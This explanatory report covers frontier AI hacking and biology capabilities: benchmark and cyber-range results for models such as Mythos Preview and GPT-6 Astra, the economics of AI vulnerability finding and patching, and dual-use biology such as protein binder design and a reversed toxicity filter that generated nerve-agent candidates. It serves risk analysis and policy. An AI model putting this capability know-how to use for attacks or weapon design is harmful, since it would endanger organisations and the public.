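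This carry-over concerns what a model can do, which is separate from how inclined it is to do harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities with users' general ratings of those models. The correlation between user ratings and safe behavior was only about 0.10. More capable models were therefore hardly any safer in their choices, even though greater ability makes a bad choice more harmful.

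### What happens when companies train for hacking directly

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reported three successive jumps in its programming models' performance on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI linked these jumps to general progress. Two months later, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described a new model as the first that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If so, the three earlier jumps happened without such training, which is good evidence that the skill carried over from programming. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI could have trained the earlier models on other kinds of security exercise.

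The new model's results show how much changed once direct training began. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), and the others from the launch announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 38.2% | 64.7% |
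| Hacking challenges (capture the flag) | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| Attacking flawed web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |

The hacking scores rose no faster than some of the scores for ordinary computer work, so it is hard to see a separate effect of the direct training. OpenAI gave the model 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and found no material change from the earlier model, according to the system card. The new model was still the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests for its "High" level. In biology, it scored about the same as the earlier model. Improvements in programming seem to carry over readily to hacking and much less, if at all, to laboratory work.

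A cleaner comparison came in August 2026, when OpenAI took its general model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it further on tasks such as finding unknown flaws and building attacks. Because GPT-5.6-Cyber, the resulting model for vetted security customers, started from Sol, the two should have similar general ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a mixed picture:

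- The specialized model was better at turning known flaws into working attacks on ExploitGym, and better at finding new flaws and judging their severity.
- It was worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI puts down to its shorter reports.
- It was also worse on ExploitBench, a harder test of building attacks, though the gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns.

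Even the improvements are difficult to interpret. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of sensitive security requests, while Sol completed 2% with its external safeguards switched off. Some of the specialized model's advantage may therefore come from refusing less often. But Sol may already have had substantial security training, in which case the comparison shows only the effect of additional training.

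OpenAI rated both models "High" for cyber capability, below "Critical". Days earlier, the company had delayed Astra, a newer general model, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A better general model apparently reached a level of hacking ability that specialized training had not produced. This supports the carry-over explanation, unless OpenAI also trained Astra heavily on hacking.

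Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes its earlier models' hacking skills as by-products of building useful assistants. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company assigned a small team to improve the model's defensive skills, namely finding flaws, patching them and testing simulated defenses. The team deliberately avoided advanced exploitation and malware.

The model's hacking scores still rose sharply. Given ten attempts at each challenge in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5%, compared with 35.9% for a model released about seven months earlier. It solved more with one attempt than Opus 4.1, a more expensive model, solved with ten. Anthropic doesn't separate the team's contribution from general progress, so we don't know how much the team's work raised the scores. But a company cannot count on purely defensive training to keep a model from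 gaining offensive skills.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Six months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from general release because of its hacking ability. The model improved most at writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that use a flaw to make a computer do what an attacker wants. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on flaws in the Firefox browser that Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had found. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

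Tests by outside researchers showed a similar difference. ExploitGym contains 898 known flaws in widely used software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 and Opus 4.6 for 15, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control of the browser component under attack for 21 of 41 flaws.

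Carlini and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, say that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that the abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements made the model better at patching flaws.

A rival explanation is that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. This is outside speculation, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Hacking suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and there is plenty of free software to practice on. Tools that detect memory errors are so reliable that all 112 bugs Opus 4.6 reported in Firefox were real, so their results would also make a good training score. Anthropic already had software environments for training programming agents and hacking tests for assessing its models'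 safety.

Anthropic knows what it trained the model on, so its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But a company could truthfully say that it had not trained a model to write exploits even if it had trained the model extensively to find and patch flaws, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Much of the skill may well have carried over from targeted defensive training.

The two explanations lead to different expectations.

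| Evidence | If the skill is mostly carry-over | If it comes mostly from hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The same model's other scores | Coding, reasoning and autonomy jump by a similar amount | Hacking jumps much further than anything else |
| Rival companies' models | They become good at hacking when they reach the same general level | They lag until their developers train them on hacking |
| Smaller and open-weight models | They stay behind until their general ability catches up | They could catch up quickly with the right exercises |
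| A company that wants to avoid the skill | It has to hold back or restrict the whole model | It can leave the exercises out |

The size of the jump does not favor either explanation. An exploit requires many steps to go right in a row, so modest progress in careful, sustained work can look like a sudden new skill. Suppose an exploit needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the exploit in about 1.2% of attempts. If general improvement raises its reliability to 95% a step, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts, roughly 30 times as often.

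### How far ahead of the trend was Mythos Preview?

A better measure compares the model with the pace of earlier progress. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, does this with an index of hacking ability called the Cyber-ECI. The index combines about 15 sets of test results. Most of them measure how well a model can build exploits, and only one explicitly measures defense.

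Averaging the scores would not work, because different models have taken different tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index adapts Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its basic form, the method gives each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and predicts the model's score as

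score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores, which puts every model on one scale even if no single test covers them all. Epoch AI also adjusted for tests on which a perfect score is impossible. For example, it treated 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym because the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow the required attack.

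Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached its level in about November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap a little, but Mythos Preview was probably ahead of GPT-5.5.

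Some people had doubted that lead because they were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Both models also scored close to the maximum on older tests, which hid the difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

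The jump is much less certain for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to partners who used Mythos Preview to search for flaws, so more searching could explain much of the increase. In curl, software that is heavily checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview improved more at avoiding false alarms and judging severity.

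If Anthropic had rewarded the model for working exploits, we would expect a jump concentrated in exploits. Carry-over from other training would produce the same pattern if a full exploit needs more steps to go right than finding a flaw does. Anthropic's team had avoided training Sonnet 4.5 in exploitation. If the company kept to that policy, the model improved most at a skill the company had chosen not to train.

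### Comparing the jump in hacking with the jump in general ability

A 7-month lead in hacking is weak evidence about its cause unless we also know how far ahead the model was in general ability. If it was 7 months ahead there too, carry-over could explain the whole jump, but if it was only 1 month ahead, most of the jump would need another explanation.

The general ability of Anthropic's models has recently improved faster than before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Mythos Preview, measures this ability with the company's own version of Epoch AI's general index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests. Anthropic fitted one line to its models' earlier progress and another to their recent progress. The recent line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods.

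Comparing these ratios with the Cyber-ECI requires converting them into months. If progress runs at *r* times its old pace for *t* months, it gets (*r* − 1) × *t* months ahead of the old trend. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace gives a lead of 6.6 months, and six months at 1.86 times gives 5.2 months. The two- and six-month periods are only illustrative, but both leads are close to Epoch AI's 7 months for hacking. Subtracting a general lead of 5 to 7 months from the interval of 3 to 13 months leaves between 0 and 8 months that targeted training could explain.

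The public numbers are compatible with Anthropic's account but too imprecise to confirm it. Anthropic says its error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large because few existing tests are hard enough to measure the model well. Anthropic's index also relies mostly on internal tests and tracks only the trend in its own models, while Epoch AI's cyber trend includes other companies' models.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the earlier trend in hacking may partly reflect targeted training, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both training models to find flaws before Mythos Preview appeared. A model exactly on trend could still have learned part of its skill from security exercises. Comparing the two leads can show whether targeted training became more important, but not how important it already was.

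### What evidence would separate the two accounts?

Anthropic could largely settle this question by disclosing, for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, what share of reinforcement learning tasks rewarded finding flaws and what share rewarded working exploits. The system card lists only public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data, followed by "substantial post-training". Anthropic attributes the general improvement to human research and withholds the details as sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more information. An auditor could likewise inspect the list of training tasks and publish only the shares.

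Comparing the early and April versions of Mythos Preview could also help answer this question, because much of the hacking skill appeared between them. If coding and reasoning scores rose just as sharply over the same period, carry-over from training in those skills is the more likely explanation. A jump in hacking alone would suggest that the model was trained on hacking exercises. Anthropic could publish this comparison without revealing anything about its methods.

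Outside researchers could train an open-weight model to build exploits and see how close it comes to Mythos Preview. If it came close, that would show that targeted training can produce this skill, though not that Anthropic used such training. It would also be worrying, because other groups could then build capable hacking models without first matching the best general models.

A controlled experiment would be more informative. A company could take one pretrained model and give three copies the same amount of reinforcement learning. The first copy would train only on ordinary programming tasks. The second would spend a tenth of its tasks finding and repairing flaws instead, and the third would spend a tenth building exploits. The first copy's improvement at exploiting flaws would show how much skill carries over from ordinary programming, and the third copy's lead over the first would show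 how much targeted training adds.

Running this experiment on a frontier model would be very expensive, and a small model might write no working exploits after any of the three training programs. A mid-sized model with easier targets would be a reasonable compromise. The second copy's results would matter most to a company that sells software repair. If that copy became nearly as good at writing exploits as the third, the company could not avoid the dangerous skill by leaving attacks out of training.

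## Who pays for AI that can break into computer systems?

A company that cannot keep hacking skill out of its models can still charge for it, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. Their customers pay for three different skills: finding software flaws, exploiting them and fixing them. Fixing a flaw means changing the program without breaking anything else, then installing the new version on every computer that runs the old one.

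| Skill | Buyers who want to defend | Buyers who want to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Software makers, and large users such as banks | Governments, criminals, and brokers who resell secret flaws |
| Exploiting flaws | Security firms that test clients' networks, and software makers who need to know how serious a flaw is | Governments, criminals and brokers |
| Fixing flaws | Software makers, for their own products; donors and a few governments, for free software | None |

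According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, governments have long found or bought *zero-days*, flaws that attackers use before a fix exists. China has a system that passes newly discovered flaws to the state, which either reports them to the software's developers or keeps them for attacks. A private researcher who finds a critical flaw in free software usually has a financial reason to sell it to a broker, a criminal or a government. Finding the flaw may cost thousands of dollars in computing, and many of the volunteers who maintain such software offer little or no reward.

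Attackers can also use the same general models as everyone else. IAPS says that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80% to 90% of an operation. In early 2026, a single attacker reportedly used AI to attack nine Mexican government organizations and took hundreds of millions of records on citizens in under two months.

### How hacking skill became a product

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of mostly large technology companies access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from everyone else. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to these partners and more than 40 other organizations, and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, the free code that most commercial programs partly rely on. It later added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. Todd (2026) reports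 in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with a separate program for vetted security teams in October. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* that Anthropic also brought in 11 firms that protect industrial systems that month. IAPS had criticized the original program for leaving out the companies that make control equipment for power grids and water plants.

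Glasswing started on free credits, but Anthropic now sells access at a list price. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, or twice that for faster service. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, a model with the dangerous skills blocked, so vetted customers don't seem to be paying extra for the ability to attack. Claude Security, the company's product for finding and repairing flaws, now also runs on Mythos 5.2.

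OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which has had two levels since August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red gives them specialized models, the newest of which at the time was GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI openly trained this model for offensive tasks, such as developing exploit chains (attacks that combine several flaws), and also trained it to refuse fewer risky requests.

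GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests for help with tasks such as exploit chains and getting past a login. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and 2.0% without its external filters, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself. These percentages measure how often a model responds, so a model could score 95% even if most of its attacks failed.

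The specialized model can find real flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of the browser's internal barriers. The researchers also report finding more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an attacker greater control over a machine.

In a comparison published by Anthropic, a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete attacks from beginning to end. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the two companies' models faced different tasks, so the gap may not mean much. Comparing Anthropic's own models is more useful. The general-purpose Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without its safeguards, more than the specialized Mythos 5.1 (61.7%).

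### Why defenders pay for attack skill

A model that is better at attacking is also a better product for defenders. Checking a report of a possible flaw may take hours, but a working exploit quickly shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false alarms partly to its skill at producing exploits. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both used the model, noted that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

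Some defenders pay a security firm to break into their network and then explain how it got in, which is called a *penetration test*. The testers need almost all the skills a criminal would. IAPS describes these tests as too expensive for many organizations and notes that commercial AI tools for them are already appearing.

Customers have also asked for models that refuse less. OpenAI presents GPT-5.6-Cyber's higher completion rate as a response to security researchers who complained that the earlier model kept refusing them. These customers were legitimate and their complaint was reasonable, and to satisfy them OpenAI trained a model to help with nearly every kind of attack on its list.

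Sales to defenders are probably still a small part of what pays for offensive skill. Anthropic's accounts do not separate security sales from the rest, but if all the Glasswing credit had been cash sales in the third quarter of 2026, it would have made up about 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. Ordinary programming customers bring in far more, and the UK's AI Security Institute regards attack skill as increasingly a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If defenders stopped buying, the models would still be good at hacking. Defenders' money matters most for the extra training on exploits and for how readily the models help.

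### What the models can break into

The AI Security Institute tests hacking skill on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a small company's network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do the same. The range had no security staff or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

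The target in a second range, "Cooling Tower", is an industrial system. The institute's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, its designers spent five months building it, followed many practices that security experts recommend, and did not deliberately include a way to break in.

| Range | Model | Complete takeovers |
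|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None in 10 attempts (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
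| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview come from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the first four rows support only a rough ranking. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are more informative, because they make a true rate below about 75% unlikely.

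The institute also estimates time horizons for shorter hacking tasks, using a stricter standard of 80% success. In February it estimated that these horizons double every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by so much that the test could barely measure their abilities. Only six of the test's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

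Attacks on Zero Energy were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. At $168 per network, an attacker with the same unrestricted model could attack a thousand such networks for $168,000.

The test was easier than a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks.

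Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more modest results. The security company tested the model on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. Even a fairly well-run company network seems to be an easier target than the best-protected individual products.

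### Do sales to defenders make software safer?

The best evidence that they do comes from large companies. Anthropic reports that by May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in these figures, and they do not show what the same money would have achieved with other tools.

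Epoch AI counted a jump in serious flaws at 21 organizations in April and May, but this is weaker evidence because spending on finding flaws probably rose sharply too. Epoch AI also cites the start-up AISLE's claim that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. If so, Mythos Preview may not have been needed to find them, but the repairs were more valuable because attackers could have found the same flaws with free tools.

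The benefit also depends on how much checking the software has already had. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw. Neglected programs probably contain more undiscovered flaws, but their maintainers have the least time to deal with reports.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its findings in open-source software. These were the totals on November 2:

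| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, which Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares with 4,866 more flaws reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because the 217 are the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that the ledger doesn't include fixes that partners such as Microsoft make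 in their own products.

The trend depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November, while the broader count rose by 208 in about two months, from 421 to 629. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the September figure of 421, taken from the dashboard. The backlog still grew. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, leaving 1,499, according to a copy of the dashboard's text quoted by Openwall (2026). By November, 4,458 were waiting, and clearing them at the broader count's autumn pace would take more than three years.

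Not all of those reports describe flaws that need fixing. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, he had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of flaws. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

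Companies fix their own systems much faster. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program, but the difference in speed makes economic sense because a company keeps the benefit of repairing its own systems, while nearly all the benefit of a volunteer's repair to a shared program goes to other people.

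VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 published flaws to Anthropic and has so far found attacks using only two of them. Across all recorded flaws, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures that the French site Clubic reported in November 2026. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of the 442. The lower number could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that maintainers fixed them in time. Although the overall share has been stable, the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled since 2025, so attackers now exploit roughly twice as many.

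### Why patching speed may decide who gains

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study the change to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not installed the patch. IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. Part of that fall may not be real, because the recent averages cannot yet include flaws that will first be exploited years after disclosure.

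Even so, building attacks faster changes who is safe. The table shows how long a system stays exposed if attackers need 23 days or 20 hours to build an attack.

| Time taken to install the patch | Exposure if attackers need 23 days | Exposure if attackers need 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | None | 13 days |
| 30 days | 7 days | 29 days |
| 90 days | 67 days | 89 days |

The organizations that used to be careful enough lose the most. One that patches every two weeks goes from no exposure to almost two weeks of it, while one that takes three months to patch was already exposed.

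Whether finding a flaw does more good than harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would have found the flaw themselves, and *L* the number of days they could have used it before anyone noticed. Let *r* be the chance that they build an attack from the published patch, *a* the days they need to build it, and *d* the days a system takes to install the patch. Finding and patching the flaw reduces expected exposure if

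*r*(*d* − *a*) < *qL*

For an ordinary flaw, *r* might be 1.4%. If installing the patch takes 90 days and building an attack takes 20 hours, the left side is about 1.2 days. Even a 1% chance that attackers would have secretly used the flaw for 200 days comes to 2 days, which is more, so the search was worthwhile.

For a flaw that attackers badly want, *r* might be 50%, which raises the left side to about 45 days. With a 10% chance of 200 days of secret use, the right side is only 20 days, so publishing the patch leaves slow organizations worse off but helps those that install it within about 41 days. These numbers are invented, apart from the 1.4% and the 20 hours, but they show why the same discovery can protect a cloud company and endanger a hospital. If attackers have better AI, *q* rises, which strengthens the case for finding flaws before they do.

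Many important organizations are slow to install security updates. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators of industrial systems in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly. About half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about half feared downtime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by advising organizations to connect less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A water company that has to shut down pumps to install an update cannot easily patch that quickly.

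Defenders also have little time before attackers get similar models. Axios reported in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, and the gap had narrowed by this July. The institute cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match the latest jumps in capability.

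Spending more on finding flaws will not get them fixed faster. Glasswing's $100 million in credits far exceeded its $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, although partners can also use the credits to write patches. Germany's Sovereign Tech Resilience program pays maintainers to fix flaws as well as researchers to find them, and IAPS recommends that the United States do something similar.

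## Does demand for AI in medicine and biology also produce help for weapon makers?

Security firms buy the dangerous skill itself, but drug companies have no comparable use for a working weapon. They want help understanding diseases, designing molecules and getting experiments to work, and a weapon maker would need some of the same help. The table divides biological work into five broad parts.

| Part of the work | Lawful buyers | Value to a weapon maker |
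|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: finding and interpreting research and data | Drug companies, hospitals, universities, students | Saves time, but gives little uplift where a textbook would do |
| Design: choosing a molecule, protein or genetic change for its effect | Drug and gene-therapy developers | Could make an agent more harmful or harder to treat |
| Laboratory troubleshooting: working out why an experiment failed | Anyone who runs a laboratory | Could stand in for an experienced colleague |
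| Production: making a reliable product in quantity | Drug and vaccine manufacturers | Turns a laboratory sample into a usable weapon |
| Acquisition and release: obtaining a dangerous agent and spreading it | Almost none, apart from biodefense agencies that study such attacks | Essential |

Much of what drug companies buy belongs in the first row or is ordinary office work. Drafting regulatory filings faster, for example, is very valuable to a drug company but doesn't help a terrorist. Neowin's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences aiming to push AI into biotech* lists literature reviews, genomic analysis and regulatory documents among the common uses, and names Sanofi, AbbVie and Novo Nordisk as early customers. Novo Nordisk also has an alliance with OpenAI that runs "from drug discovery to commercial", according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind, its drug discovery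 AI*.

Almost no customers want the capability in the last row, but models can still be good at it. Before releasing Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had five three-person teams use an early version to write scenarios for a biological catastrophe. The non-expert teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps. They found the model most helpful with delivery and dissemination, where help has almost no commercial market, and least helpful with acquisition and production. These are the teams' own impressions, and reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

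### What life-science customers get

OpenAI sells a model called GPT-Rosalind for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the model's first customers. To get access, an organization must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff. OpenAI published no charges for the model during a preview that began in April, and list prices took effect in October.

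OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* compares an updated GPT‑Rosalind with GPT-5.5 on three tests that OpenAI designed. The updated model builds on the programming and tool-use skills of GPT-5.5, which is a general model.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry (MedChemBench) | 25.1% | 27.5% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology (GeneBench) | 20.4% | 21.6% |
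| Troubleshooting and improving laboratory work (LabWorkBench) | 55.8% | 63.2% |

The general model already had most of the skill in every row, so specialization added fairly little. It added most in laboratory troubleshooting, a skill that every legitimate laboratory wants and that could also substantially help a weapon maker.

Anthropic offers its strongest biology skills through a Life Sciences Verification Program and now lists Mythos 5.2 as available to the scientists it has vetted. In *Expanding support for scientists*, the company also offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and nonprofit laboratories, and up to $50,000 in credits per research project. Giving this much away looks more like investing in future demand than running a business that already pays for itself.

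Protein design is a prominent example of what AI can do for medicine. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein in the body and blocking it, so an early step in making a drug is finding a *binder*, a molecule that attaches firmly to the target protein. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it reported that the model had sped up parts of this work about tenfold for its in-house experts. Given design software but no human help, the model chose where the binder should attach to each target, ran the software and recovered from its own failures. It produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 targets.

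Anthropic itself chose the label "strong candidate", and it was still investigating the candidates. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported laboratory results for two other models. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced a similar experiment, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives the numbers.

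| Experiment | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Targets with at least one binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 | 1,320 | 354 (27%) | 14 of 15 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 | 322 | 35 (11%) | 5 of 5 |

The companies used different targets and methods, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. Claude ran publicly available protein-design programs, much as a human specialist would. GPT-6.2 worked out the proteins' three-dimensional shapes itself, and specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. 凤凰网 compares OpenAI's 11% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design program. Anthropic says the typical rate today is 10% to 15%.

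Higher success rates save laboratory work. A company that wants ten binders has to test about 92 designs at OpenAI's rate, but 28 or 29 at the 35% that Mythos Preview reached when it worked on one target at a time. GPT-6 models did much better when they started from antibodies that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound.

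The worry is about the general skill of designing biological sequences to do a chosen job. In the Mythos 5 safety report, Anthropic describes that skill as an early ingredient in many routes to harm, including enhanced pathogens and new toxins. A protein that attaches to a target in a tumor is not itself a weapon, and binding is only the first of many steps toward a drug.

### A toxicity filter run in reverse

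The clearest demonstration that one tool can help both drug developers and weapon makers came from chemistry, before ChatGPT existed. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which a small drug-discovery company changed the goal of its own software. The software invents molecules and scores them. Normally, a molecule gains points for its predicted effect on a disease and loses points for predicted toxicity, which steers the search away from molecules that would poison patients. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded toxicity instead.

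In less than six hours, the software produced about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them.

Drug companies have good reason to pay for accurate toxicity predictions, since a drug that proves toxic can waste years of work. But every improvement in the predictions also helps someone who reverses the search to look for toxic molecules. Developers can't prevent this by removing the knowledge of what is toxic, because the predictions depend on it.

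The experiment covered only design. Predictions can be wrong, and someone would still have to make the molecule, which is hard and dangerous. Known nerve agents are already lethal, so a list of new ones gives little help to a group that cannot make those. The list might matter more to a state program looking for agents that no treaty or detector covers.

### The viral-shell test

Gene therapy raises the same problem with viruses. It treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, and viruses are good at getting into cells. According to Century of Bio, developers replace the virus's own genome with the treatment and re-engineer its protein shell so that it reaches the right part of the body. They also have to stop the immune system from recognizing the virus. A common choice is adeno-associated virus (AAV), which does not cause disease.

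A change to the shell may help it reach its destination, but may also stop it from assembling at all. Anthropic tested whether its models could tell which changes would do so, using 1,000 altered AAV shells from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the models could not have memorized the answers. The test had three steps:

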